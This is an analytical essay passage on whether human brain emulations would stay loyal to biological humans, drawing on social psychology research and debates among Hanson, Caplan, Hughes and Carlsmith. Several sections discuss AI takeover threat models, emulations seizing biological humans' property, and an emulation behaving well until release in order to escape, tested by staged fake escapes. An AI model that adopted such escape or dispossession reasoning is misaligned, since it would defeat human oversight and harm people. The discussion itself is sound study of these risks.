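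The study has serious weaknesses. It had only two groups of boys, all from similar backgrounds, and the adults arranged everything. Michael Billig argued in 1976 that the experimenters were a third group, and the most powerful one. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry describes how staff encouraged the hostility. She also describes a camp that Sherif ran in 1953, where the boys made friends before the researchers divided them. The boys refused to turn on each other, and Sherif abandoned the experiment. Tyerman and Spencer (1983) also found no such hostility among British sea scouts who already knew one another and competed at their annual camp.

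The failures may be a better guide to the first emulations than the success, because the Rattlers and Eagles met as strangers, whereas early emulations would have friends and relatives among biological humans. Those ties might not prevent conflict, though. Tajfel and Turner point out that in some of Sherif's camps, friendships disappeared easily once the boys were in opposing groups.

The shared problems at Robbers Cave may have worked by making the boys feel like one group. Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed this idea into the common in-group identity model, which holds that people treat outsiders better when they see them as members of a larger shared group. In a 1989 experiment, Gaertner, Dovidio and two colleagues merged pairs of three-person groups into groups of six. Bias shrank, mainly because people came to like the former outsiders more. For emulations and biological humans,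 the obvious larger group is humanity. Emulations would start out believing that they belong to it, and biological humans could strengthen that shared identity by accepting them as members.

Groups that share an identity can still fight over which of them best represents it. Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel argued in 1999 that each subgroup tends to see itself as typical of the whole and the other as a poor version of it. Emulations might see themselves as the main line of humanity and biological humans as slow relatives, while biological humans might see emulations as copies of real people.

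### Would the other divisions survive?

The best reason to expect a divide between emulations and biological humans is that they would differ in many ways at once. Catholics and Protestants may live on the same street and work in the same factory, but in Hanson's scenario, emulations and biological humans would differ in speed, where they live, how they get their income and probably their legal status. Disputes over taxes, energy and voting rights would then have the same people on each side. Rejection by biological humans could also strengthen the emulations' group identity.

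There is some evidence that such alignment is dangerous among biological humans. Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, compared more than 100 countries and found that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to begin where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity than where they coincided with it. This is a correlation, and the countries differ in many other ways. But Brewer reached a similar view from psychology, arguing that people who belong to many overlapping groups depend less on any one of them and so have less reason to fight for it.

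Emulations would belong to many of the same groups as some biological humans from the start, sharing their languages, religions and football teams. Firms and investments would also link the two. Emulations would also be divided among themselves, since people tend to compete hardest with those they can compare themselves to. Tajfel and Turner describe an experiment in which children dividing payments treated a group less fairly when its performance was relevant to their own. An emulated law firm would compare itself with other emulated law firms, and an ambitious clan with other clans. Biological humans might be too slow for emulations to see them as rivals.

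A reader's comment under Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* makes a related objection about AI in general, which the reader attributes to Hanson. Smart people could in principle join together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and hardly think of themselves as a group. The commenter argues that AIs are not a natural coalition either. Anyone planning a violent takeover has to tell potential allies, and any of them might object and expose the plan. Future struggles for power would probably divide people and AIs along other lines, rather than set humans against AIs.

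This is a good objection to the idea that emulations would unite automatically, but the analogy weakens as emulations become more separate. Intelligence varies by degree, with no obvious place to draw a border, and smart people have parents, spouses and neighbours of every level of ability. A sharp, visible border would separate emulations from biological humans, and it might also be a convenient signal for an attack. Emulations could resemble smart people in the first years and something closer to a separate nation later, when most of them had never had a biological friend.

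Division among emulations would not necessarily protect biological humans either. Another reader replied that, unless many AIs are reliably well disposed, the other outcomes could look much the same to us as a united front. Two alliances of emulations fighting over a power grid might badly harm the biological humans who also depended on it, even if neither alliance was hostile to them.

### Hanson's charge of partiality

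Hanson thinks the fear of digital successors is a case of "us" and "them". In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written after a series of recorded conversations about AI risk, he says the best single explanation for people's disagreements is how far they "other" the AIs. People who favour their own race or nation tend to think worse of outsiders' motives and to exaggerate what outsiders have in common. Hanson sees the same pattern in people who worry about AI, who expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at uniting for a revolution than he does. He argues that future biological humans will also have strange values and displace the generations before them, perhaps violently. He says this holds even more strongly in the world of *The Age of Em*. In his view, law and competition do more than goodwill to keep the peace among humans, and he sees no good reason to feel very partial to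 biological descendants over digital ones.

Hanson's evidence is that these worried beliefs tend to occur together, which he thinks would otherwise be puzzling. It doesn't seem very puzzling, because someone who concludes that AIs will have alien values also has a reason to expect deception and revolt, even without any group feeling.

Carlsmith replies that Hanson's argument assumes, without enough support, that AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill people, seize property or create a worthless future. If they are more likely to do these things, fearing them isn't prejudice, just as it isn't prejudice to keep a murderous neighbour away from your children, however different he is from you in other ways. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that AIs will fit into a human economy to claiming that they will have roughly human values. He also doubts that laws will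 keep protecting humans once AIs have most of the hard power. But he shares some of Hanson's unease about trying to control what future minds value.

Carlsmith's doubt about alien values has much less force against a faithful copy of a human brain, at least at first, so Hanson's charge is stronger for emulations than for other AI. The doubt about law is just as strong for emulations, because it concerns who holds power, whatever they are made of.

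Hanson says that the line between humans and AI produces more partiality than almost any other, which also creates a problem for his own optimism. If he is right, this partiality is a feature of human minds, which emulations would have. They would start out feeling, as their originals did, that "we" are the humans and "they" are the machines. Whether that feeling protected biological humans would depend on whether emulations eventually saw themselves as humans or machines.

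## How human treatment of emulations would shape their loyalty

Biological humans would greatly influence how emulations saw themselves. An emulated teacher from Toronto would wake up believing she was Canadian, human and the owner of a flat. If her bank, union and government all told her otherwise, she would have less reason to keep feeling that she belonged with them.

### Rejection and group identity

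Discrimination doesn't always leave people with low self-esteem, and Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey (1999), in *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans*, proposed the rejection-identification model to explain why. In the model, believing that the majority will keep rejecting your group is harmful, but it also draws you closer to your own group because people want to belong somewhere, and this makes up for some of the harm. They tested the model with questionnaires asking African Americans how readily they blamed racial prejudice for past and imagined setbacks. Those who blamed prejudice more tended to identify more with other African Americans, and stronger identification went with greater well-being.

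Answers collected at a single time are weak evidence about causes, because people who identify strongly with a group may be quicker to notice prejudice against it. Branscombe and colleagues tested that possibility statistically and preferred their own model. They also cite an experiment in which people with body piercings identified more with one another after researchers led them to expect more discrimination.

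Studies that follow people over time give more mixed results. Ramos, Cassidy and colleagues (2012), in *A longitudinal investigation of the rejection-identification hypothesis*, note that several studies support the rejection-identification model and others contradict it. Del Toro, Hughes and Way (2021), in *Inter-Relations Between Ethnic-Racial Discrimination and Ethnic-Racial Identity*, followed 387 adolescents from the age of 11 or 12. Those who reported more discrimination from their peers were less committed to their ethnic identity a year later and felt less positive about their own group. Discrimination by adults outside school had neither effect. Some rejected emulations might therefore band together, while others might avoid fellow emulations as much as possible.

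The kind of rejection probably matters too. Research reviewed by Branscombe and colleagues suggests that people respond as individuals when they blame one bigot, and more collectively when many members of the other group discriminate against them. If emulations respond the same way, a law against their owning property would unite them more than a rude landlord would. Resentment also depends on whether people think the treatment is unfair. An emulation of someone who had always thought of copies as machines might accept being treated as a machine, at least for a while.

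Excluding a group from government seems to raise the risk of violence. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) examined ethnic groups' access to state power around the world since 1946. Groups without a share of power were more likely to start an armed conflict with the government, especially if they had lost power recently, had fought before or had more capacity to mobilize. Governments may exclude groups because they expect trouble from them, so exclusion may not explain the whole difference. The finding about recent loss is still worrying, because an emulation without a vote would remember having had one as a biological human.

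### What the public thinks

Emulations might resent a company that owned, reset or deleted them, or a government that taxed or banned copying. Such treatment would be easier to defend if most people thought emulations had no experiences.

Most people may well doubt that emulations are conscious. In experiments with 3,455 participants, Ladak and Caviola (2025), in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, asked people to imagine future AI systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, participants thought such systems were about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. Ratings were higher when the system was an exact digital copy of a human brain, and highest when a human gradually turned into the system while keeping the same memories and personality. Ratings also varied widely between participants, with many very low and others very high. These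 were reactions to imaginary cases, and people might answer differently about an emulated relative they spoke to regularly.

Sympathy doesn't necessarily lead to support for rights. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed a total of 3,500 Americans in 2021 and 2023 for *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). In 2023, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, but only 38 per cent supported legal rights for it, and 69 per cent supported a ban on creating it.

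Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts for forecasts about "digital minds", meaning computer systems that have experiences. About 50 of them answered the questions on public opinion, assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median forecasts were that, ten years after its creation, 60 per cent of citizens would believe that digital minds exist, 50 per cent would want to protect them from harm, and 30 per cent would support civil rights for them, such as self-ownership. Only a tenth of the experts expected a majority to support civil rights. But the median expert thought it 70 per cent likely that at least 10,000 digital minds would persistently demand such rights.

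These forecasts may be too high, because the sample probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously. But emulations might do better than the systems the experts had in mind, since they would have names, families and old friends. Their demands are easier to predict than the public's response, because a faithful copy of someone who valued freedom would ask for it.

One participant in the survey suggested that economic interest might affect what people believe about digital minds. People who relied on cheap digital labour, but thought digital minds would have rights, could avoid the conflict by deciding that their workers weren't digital minds.

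### Safety measures as mistreatment

Biological humans could also mistreat emulations out of caution. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that creates an emulation called Emma in 2080 and wants to make sure she is safe before selling her labour. They describe ten ways the company's safety efforts would probably wrong her.

One concern is wrongful destruction, because the company repeatedly deletes versions of Emma, each plausibly a distinct person. The company might plead self-defence, but many of these versions are too confused to threaten anybody, and the company created whatever danger the later ones pose. Bradley and Saad compare the deletions to assassinating innocent scientists because someone might misuse their abilities.

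Another is wrongful deception. An emulation that wanted to escape could behave well until its release, so the company needs to know what Emma would do if she thought nobody could stop her. To find out, it repeatedly tricks her into believing she has escaped. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tries again.

The company might reply that Emma's life is good on balance and that it would never have created her without the tests. Bradley and Saad answer with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that you can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. They want developers to wait until these problems are solved, though they don't claim that ethical testing is impossible.

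Emma begins as an average of thousands of brains, so she needs far more adjustment than a faithful copy of one sane volunteer would. Even so, a nervous government might insist on similar tests for the volunteer's copy. Erasing the copy's memory of the tests would remove the grievance only from that copy. Other emulations could read the records and resent the tests, as people in former colonies still resent what was done to their great-grandparents.

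Deception might do the most lasting damage to loyalty. An emulation that knew humans staged tests of its loyalty could not be sure that an offer of freedom was real, so it would have little reason to honour a bargain. The same doubt might stop it from rebelling, since any chance to rebel could be another test, but only for as long as the doubt lasted.

### Would emulations be slaves?

The economist Bryan Caplan expects most emulations to be "effectively slaves". He thinks most people, and therefore most legal systems, will not count them as human. Biological humans will at first choose which brains to copy and what situation each copy wakes up in, and only self-interest will limit what they do. Owners in the past often had to offer slaves rewards because they didn't know how much each one could produce. Threatening to kill everyone whose output was below the 90th percentile would have meant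 killing nine slaves in ten. With emulations, an owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieved and demand the same from all the others. Caplan doesn't fear a revolt, because owners would choose docile people to copy. He also doubts that emulations would be conscious, and if they weren't, they wouldn't suffer.

In *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that slave owners have relied on pain mainly for simple work that is easy to watch, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Slaves with complex jobs usually had more discretion and often kept some of their earnings, because fear discourages initiative and a resentful expert can do a lot of damage. Most emulations would have complex jobs. The first ones would also be copies of successful volunteers from societies that forbid slavery, who would not agree to a scan if they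 expected to wake up as slaves.

In an exchange on Econlib, Caplan replies that research on motivation mostly covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. Their success shows that people can do excellent work under terror, but not that terror made their work better.

The economist Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, complained that some of Robin Hanson's historical claims are wrong. For instance, Hanson says that slaves made up about 10 per cent of the population of the American South, but by 1860 the figure was about a third. Slavery can evidently become much more common than Hanson suggests when the law supports it and the work suits it.

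Two readers' comments support Hanson's case better than his historical evidence does. Under Hanson's post, one reader points out that slavery gains an owner little when free workers earn barely more than their upkeep. If hardware costs $1,000 a year and a free emulation will work for $1,001, enslaving it saves at most a dollar a year, less than the cost of a guard. The saving would be larger if wages were well above upkeep, and Hanson's own estimate allows for wages up to four times upkeep. Under Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey notes that an owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them alone for years of their own time. The owner would need emulated overseers, who might sympathize with the workers.

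Caplan's prediction about public attitudes fits the surveys fairly well, but his confidence that emulations would be docile is harder to justify. Owners would want workers who could run companies and solve new problems but would never use those abilities against them, and nobody knows how often those traits go together. Hanson accepts that slavery might still suit some jobs and that, where it was legal, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill all of them. That outcome might be more dangerous for biological humans than the one Caplan describes, because millions of slaves would exist alongside free emulations with the money and power to act on their behalf.

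### Accepting, taxing or restricting emulations

Hanson's 1994 essay recommends accepting uploads or, at worst, taxing them, and advises against delaying or segregating them. He argues that delay would increase inequality because computers would keep getting cheaper, so whoever uploaded first after a long ban could make more copies and run them faster.

In their debate, Hanson and Hughes disagreed about how much regulation could achieve. Hughes wanted limits on copying and laws such as one reserving at least 30 per cent of every upload's computing time for its own enrichment. He argued that people who might exist have no rights, so preventing copies wrongs nobody. Hanson thought that creating lives worth living is good, and that preventing vast numbers of them counts against a policy.

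Hanson also doubted that governments could enforce such laws. In his example, an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An upload who needs 10,000 workers would legally have to pay them $1,000,000 a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself instead, they cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and none of them is likely to report him. To stop him, a government might have to inspect every computer capable of running an upload. It would also need every other government to cooperate, since a single country without the rule could attract all the work. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance, but he hoped that technology would make enforcement cheap.

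A limit on copying would probably harm emulations' loyalty much less than ownership or deletion would. Existing emulations would have fewer rivals for work and might even support the limit, as some workers now support limits on immigration. Inspections to enforce it would be a bigger problem, because searching a computer could mean searching the mind of an emulation running on it.

### Votes and separate territories

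Giving emulations the same rights as everyone else is the obvious way to earn their loyalty, but equal rights would normally include a vote. At Hanson's figure of $1 a year per emulation, someone could run enough of them to outvote a country of 50 million people for about $50 million a year, far less than a US presidential campaign costs. Biological humans might therefore lose power by treating emulations decently, and they could find it hard to take the votes back.

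Friendly voters might not stay friendly. Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5 per cent chance of taking biological humans' property. If about a hundred generations pass in a calendar year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 40 per cent. This calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent, whereas a custom that has survived fifty generations may be safer than a new one. Still, it shows why biological humans might hesitate to rely on goodwill alone.

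Giving each original one vote, shared among all their copies, would remove the incentive to make copies for votes, but it could leave emulations with almost no political power. Suppose there are eight billion biological humans and a trillion emulations, all copies of 1,000 people. Biological humans would have less than 1 per cent of the votes if every mind had one. With one vote per original, the trillion emulations would share 1,000 votes, about one for every eight million biological voters. The emulations would then have nearly as much reason to feel excluded as if they had no votes.

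Hughes tentatively suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. In the first, all the copies of one person might count once, and in the second each copy might count separately. If new laws needed both chambers' approval, neither side could use its numbers to rob the other. But either chamber could also block reform, so the arrangement would protect whatever laws were in force when it began. Emulations would have little reason to accept it if those laws still treated them as property.

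Governments could also grant emulations other rights before the right to vote. In many countries, foreign residents can own property, change jobs and go to court but can't vote in national elections, and few of them rebel violently. The same rights would protect emulations from the worst treatment. But most foreign residents are citizens of another country, while emulations might not be citizens anywhere.

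Separate jurisdictions would give emulations a place where they could be citizens. Hughes discusses Russell Wallace's proposal for a powerful, friendly AI to set up separate regions for uploads and biological humans and stop either from interfering with the other. Hughes objected that outsiders sometimes have good reason to intervene, for example when a government abuses its own people, and that an AI strong enough to guard the border would need to be accountable to someone. Separation would also add a political border to the differences that already divided the two groups. Hanson would rather put emulations and biological humans under the same laws, so that neither group could easily attack the other's rights without endangering its own.

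## Speed differences and the perception of slow minds

Emulations would not find it easy to talk with biological humans, even if both lived under the same laws. At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation would wait 1,000 subjective minutes, nearly 17 hours, for a biological friend to give a one-minute answer. The friend would notice no delay, because the emulation could think about its next remark for a subjective hour in 3.6 seconds.

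The waiting grows in proportion to the speed-up. This table assumes that people pause for 0.2 seconds before replying and speak 150 words a minute, which is about normal:

| What the biological human does | Calendar time | At 10 times | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses before replying | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds | 20 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| Says one word | 0.4 seconds | 4 seconds | 40 seconds | 6.7 minutes |
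| Gives a one-minute answer | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1.7 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Sleeps for a night | 8 hours | 3.3 days | 33 days | 11 months |

Even at 10 times human speed, an emulation would find it very tedious to listen to a human live. It would do better to record the whole answer and play it back at a normal pace, so the conversation would become an exchange of voice messages. At 100 times, it would resemble email between busy people, and at 1,000 times, an exchange of letters. A chat in which a human friend spoke ten times for a minute each would then last a week for the emulation. Friendships could survive this, since people used to keep them up across oceans with letters that took months. Governments would have to negotiate across the same delays.

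In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed that watches a friend drop a teacup (quoted in Milan, 2024, *On the potential of superfast minds*). The cup sinks toward the carpet for several hours, long enough to order a new one, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A one-metre fall would actually seem to last about 75 minutes at that speed.) Bostrom adds that a fast mind might spend its time mainly with other fast minds rather than with "bradytelic, molasses-like humans", using a biological term for lineages that evolve unusually slowly. This is conjecture, but there is some evidence about how people regard things that move slowly.

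### Timescale bias

Morewedge, Preston and Wegner argue in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007) that people attribute more mind to things that move at about human speed than to faster or slower things. In their first study, 240 people rated animals, plants and rocks on how fast they move and how much they appear to have a mind. The closer something seemed to human speed, the more mind people attributed to it. On a scale from 0 to 115, humans scored 108 for mind, Venus flytraps 32, sunflowers 11 and rocks 6. Among the animals, closeness to human speed predicted the mind ratings, but brain weight did not.

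People already have opinions about sloths and hummingbirds, so the researchers then showed 63 students films of unfamiliar robots, animated shapes and action figures. They played each film at about human walking pace, much more slowly or much faster. Students rated the figures most conscious, intelligent and deliberate at the human pace, and least so at the fastest. In another study, 49 students watched people walk along a city street at about 0.7, 1.4 or 2 metres a second. The students thought the walkers at the middle speed were the most intelligent and competent, and the slowest walkers the least.

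In the last study, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob that oozed down a street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob always moved at the same speed, but the people in the background moved either as fast as the blob, about a third as fast or about three times as fast. Students gave the blob the most credit for having a mind when the people matched its speed. The effect was small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings, but it suggests that the perception of a mind depends on its speed relative to whatever else is moving nearby.

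Later studies have not fully supported this account. Zhuzha (2011), in *Attributing Mind to Others*, an undergraduate thesis, did not find the bias when 67 students watched people walk at speeds within the normal range. The slow walkers in the original films moved more slowly than people normally do, so they may have just looked odd. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, showed the original films to 147 students, who rated average-speed walkers higher on good mental traits such as cleverness and compassion, but lower on bad ones such as scheming and deceit. Scheming also requires a mind, so if average speed made people seem to have more mind, those ratings should have risen too. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that people just like walkers with a normal pace better. They tested only human walkers, so the original explanation might still hold for robots and animals.

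### From slow walkers to slow humans

All these observers lived at human speed. Applying the findings to emulations assumes that a sped-up mind would come to treat its new pace as normal. A fast emulation might then see biological humans somewhat as people now see plants. Morewedge and colleagues note that plants turn toward light too slowly for most people to see any purpose in it, although a time-lapse film can make them look as if they want the sun. The researchers think the observer's own group probably helps set the normal pace, but they leave the question open. Nobody has tested an observer whose own pace of thought had changed.

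The closest evidence is mixed. *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions* (Mather, Sharman and Parsons, 2017) found that after people watched fast-forward video of walkers for 30 seconds, other clips had to be sped up before the movement looked natural to them. An emulation surrounded by fast colleagues might adjust in the same way. But each experiment had only five participants, and the fastest playback was less than 1.5 times normal speed. Zhuzha secretly timed participants as they walked down a corridor to drop off a questionnaire, and found no sign that they attributed more mind to people who walked at the same speed as they did.

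The comparison with plants also depends on the speed-up. At 1,000 times human speed, a person walking at 1.35 metres a second would appear to move at 1.35 millimetres a second, about as fast as a snail. Bamboo, one of the fastest-growing plants, can grow about 90 centimetres in a day. A walker would look as slow as growing bamboo only at a speed-up of more than 100,000 times.

Emulations would often have better evidence of human minds than movement. A letter looks the same however long it took to write, and an emulation could speed up recordings of biological humans until they seemed normal. An observer's beliefs about what it is watching also matter. Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution of Intentionality*, found that people's judgments about moving figures depended on what the figures looked like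 and what the experimenters called them, as well as on their apparent speed. An emulation that knew a slow figure was its mother would therefore be unlikely to think she had no mind.

Predictability may do more than slow movement to make humans seem mindless to emulations. According to *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010), a car that responds perfectly predictably seems mindless, but one that stalls and lurches can seem to have a mind of its own. An emulation waiting 17 hours for a human friend's one-minute answer could work out what the friend was likely to say. If it usually guessed right, the friend might start to seem like a machine with a long delay.

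Slow motion can also make actions seem more deliberate. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) found that viewers of slow-motion video judged an action more intentional because the actor seemed to have more time. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, this happened even when viewers knew how much time had passed. Results from football are mixed. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* reports that referees punished hard tackles more severely after seeing them in slow motion, but *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* reports no significant difference in how intentional elite officials thought fouls were. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a half-second shove would last more than eight minutes. An emulation watching it live might blame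 the person for not stopping, rather than think he had no mind.

### Feeling, planning and being seen as less than human

People can think someone is slow-witted and still think he can suffer. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had people compare the mental capacities of characters such as an infant, a frog, a robot and God. The answers fell along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity for feelings such as hunger, fear, pain and joy (Science News, *Two dimensions of mind perception*), and agency is the capacity for things such as planning, memory and self-control. People thought a five-month-old infant had a lot of experience and much less agency, while God had a lot of agency and almost no experience. They tended to hold characters with agency responsible for their actions and to want to protect characters with experience. Urquiza-Haas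 and Kotrschal (2015) cite this work as evidence that people more readily grant moral rights to beings they think can feel pleasure and pain.

The original timescale studies asked mostly about intelligence, thought and intention, and never about pain. In a pilot study by Hernandez and colleagues, students rated slow walkers about as capable of feeling pain as people who walked at average speed (5.06 against 4.86 out of 7). If emulations reacted the same way, they might see biological humans as somewhat like infants. They would not want to hurt humans, but they might make decisions for them and control their property, as parents do with children.

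In psychology, dehumanization means seeing others as having less of a human mind or less human worth. In *Dehumanization* (2006), Nick Haslam distinguishes two forms. The animalistic form denies people what separates humans from animals, such as reason, self-control and refinement. The mechanistic form denies them what separates humans from machines, such as warmth, emotion and individuality. Emulations would be more likely to see slow biological humans as animals or children, while biological humans would be more likely to see emulations as machines. The survey participants who thought a perfectly humanlike AI would be about as conscious as an ant were already close to the mechanistic view.

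Nour Kteily and colleagues measured dehumanization directly in *The Ascent of Man* (2015). They showed people the familiar drawing of an ape-like ancestor evolving in stages into an upright modern human, and asked them to place groups on it with a slider from 0 to 100. American participants put Americans at about 91 on average and Arabs at about 81. People who gave Arabs lower ratings were more likely to support harsh measures against them, even after the researchers controlled for how much they disliked Arabs.

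In *"They See Us as Less Than Human"* (2016), Kteily, Gordon Hodson and Emile Bruneau found that people who believed another group dehumanized them tended to dehumanize that group in return. If biological humans saw emulations as less than human, emulations could easily find out, and they might come to look down on biological humans even if speed had no effect.

These are mostly correlations, and people who already want to harm a group may dehumanize it to justify themselves. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017), by Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham, gives better evidence about causes. In its experiments, describing victims in dehumanizing terms made people more willing to harm them for gain, such as money, but not more willing to harm those they thought deserved it.

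### Cruelty toward people with minds

Several critics doubt that dehumanization explains much cruelty. In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021), the psychologist Harriet Over points out that propaganda that calls people rats or lice usually also calls them traitors, criminals or schemers. Only people can commit treason, so the propagandists must also have thought of their victims as human. Paul Bloom argues in *The Root of All Cruelty?* (2017) that much cruelty depends on recognising the victim's mind, since nobody would try to humiliate someone they thought incapable of shame. Johannes Lang similarly argues in *Questioning Dehumanization* (2010) that perpetrators in Nazi camps often wanted to feel power over another person, which they could not have felt over an object.

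Alexander Landry and colleagues tested some of this in *Dehumanization and mass violence* (2022) by counting words for mental states in Nazi propaganda. In the years before the Holocaust, the propaganda described Jews as having less and less of a human mental life, as the dehumanization theory predicts. After the killing began, Jews were described as having more agency, which fits the critics' view better. Landry and colleagues suggest that propagandists had begun to portray Jews as capable of planning but evil.

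If the critics are right, emulations that saw biological humans as mindless would have little reason to torment them, but also less reason to hold back when they wanted something biological humans had. Rai and his colleagues found that dehumanization mattered when the motive was gain, and in Hanson's scenario emulations would often have something to gain from biological humans' land or electricity. Biological humans' slowness could therefore make emulations more likely to dispossess them without making emulations more likely to hate them. Hatred would probably be more likely if emulations saw biological humans as clever enemies who staged tests of their loyalty and kept them from voting.

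### Memories of being slow

Probably the best reason to doubt the comparison with plants is that every emulation copied from an adult would remember being a biological human, whereas no human has ever been a plant. The emulation would know from experience that a person who looks slow to it can still be witty. This reason would weaken with time, though, because an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through about 82 subjective years in its first calendar month. By then, its life at human speed might seem as distant as early childhood does to an old person. Employers who wanted emulations to stay in touch with biological humans could start new copies from early saved states, and those copies would remember life at human speed as recent.

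Emulations could also slow down to talk to humans, which would save money according to Hanson's cost estimate. But during an hour's phone call, an emulation that normally ran at 1,000 times human speed would miss 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, of its colleagues' lives. If it spent a weekend with its biological parents, it would miss five and a half years, and its job would probably be gone when it got back. It could send a copy instead, but then only the copy would remember the visit.

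Emulations who already lived slowly would be better intermediaries. Hanson told MIT IDE that an emulation would have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century and would then have to retire to a slower speed. Retired emulations could talk with biological humans directly and explain them to faster emulations. If the speed gap were too wide for one intermediary, a chain of emulations running at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times human speed could relay messages. Each would wait ten subjective minutes for an answer that took the next slower one a subjective minute to give.

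These retirees might also be natural allies for biological humans. If fast emulations looked down on slow minds, they would also look down on slow emulations, which some of them would soon become. Hanson expects retirees and biological humans to care greatly about what comes after the emulation era, which both would have to live through at a pace that gave them little time to react.

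## Attachment to biological family and friends over time

An emulation that had a low opinion of slow minds in general might still love its mother. How much this would protect biological humans depends on how long such attachments last and how many people they cover.

### Hamilton's rule and how people recognise kin

Biologists usually explain why animals help their relatives with a rule that William Hamilton proposed in 1964. The rule, which *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* summarises, is that helping pays in evolutionary terms when

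relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper

Benefit and cost here mean effects on reproduction. Relatedness is roughly the share of genes two individuals inherited from the same recent ancestors. It is 0.5 for parent and child or for full siblings, 0.25 for grandparent and grandchild, and 0.125 for first cousins. Giving up one child of your own so that your sister can raise three more satisfies the rule, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 1, but doing the same for a first cousin doesn't, since 0.125 × 3 is only 0.375.

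Hamilton's rule describes which tendencies natural selection favours. People don't calculate relatedness before they help a brother, so an emulation might still help its mother even though software has no genes to pass on. *Family ties* points out that even among biological humans, favouring relatives isn't by itself evidence for the rule, which also depends on how much the donor and the recipient each need the resources.

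People inherit a rough way of telling who their relatives are. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) asked 154 people aged 16 to 21 how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. Older siblings who had seen their mother caring for the newborn were generous regardless of how long they had lived with the child. Younger siblings can't have seen this, and their generosity rose with the number of years they had shared a home. Years together predicted generosity better than beliefs about genetic relatedness did, even when people believed a sibling was adopted or a step-sibling. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* likewise found that living together had more influence than genes. These are correlations, but Lieberman and her colleagues found no link between years together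 and generosity to people other than the sibling, so stable homes are unlikely to be simply making people kinder in general.

The effects of a shared childhood are presumably stored in the brain, so a faithful copy would keep them. An emulation that had lost its genetic link to its brother would be much like a woman who learns at 40 that her brother was adopted, and who would probably go on caring about him. The emulation might care less about relatives born after the scan. It would know that a girl was its sister's daughter, but it would never have lived with her or held her as a baby.

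### Two kinds of generation

Family loyalty usually weakens over the generations, and migrants show how quickly. *Asian Americans, Charitable Giving and Remittances* (Im and Budiman, 2024) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 7,006 Asian American adults. In the previous year, 27 per cent had sent money to someone in the Asian country they or their ancestors came from. The share was 37 per cent among immigrants who had arrived within the past 20 years, 28 per cent among those who had been in the United States longer, 15 per cent among immigrants' children and 4 per cent in later generations.

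Identity shifts similarly across generations. Salud America!'s *How Do Latinos in the U.S. View Their Identity?* reports that 27 per cent of Latino immigrants see themselves as typical Americans, compared with 60 per cent of the second generation and 72 per cent of later generations. Migrants' children can only acquire an attachment to the old country second-hand. In *Inheriting the Homeland?*, Soehl found that their ties to it depend strongly on how their parents raised them.

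Copying an emulation does not in itself weaken its attachment to biological family. Suppose technicians scan a 40-year-old engineer, copy the emulation the next day, copy the copy, and repeat this a hundred times. The hundredth copy will remember the engineer's mother as well as the first did, because it also remembers growing up with her. If the technicians wait 50 subjective years before making a copy, that copy will start with whatever attachment is left, but any loss will come from the passing years rather than the copying. Emulations are therefore more like migrants, who remember the family they left, than like migrants' children, unless emulations eventually raise children who have never known a biological human.

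Copying would leave less time for contact with each copy, though. A million copies of the engineer would all love the same mother, and speaking to each of them for one minute would take her almost two years without sleep.

Practical ties can also outlast the migrant generation. Ventura (2025), in *An Argument for Asking about Transnational Assets in Surveys*, found that about 44 per cent of second-generation Latinos owned land or a home in their family's country of origin, compared with 37 per cent of immigrants. Some of them probably inherited the property, so owning it is weak evidence of how much they care about people there.

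### New company and distance

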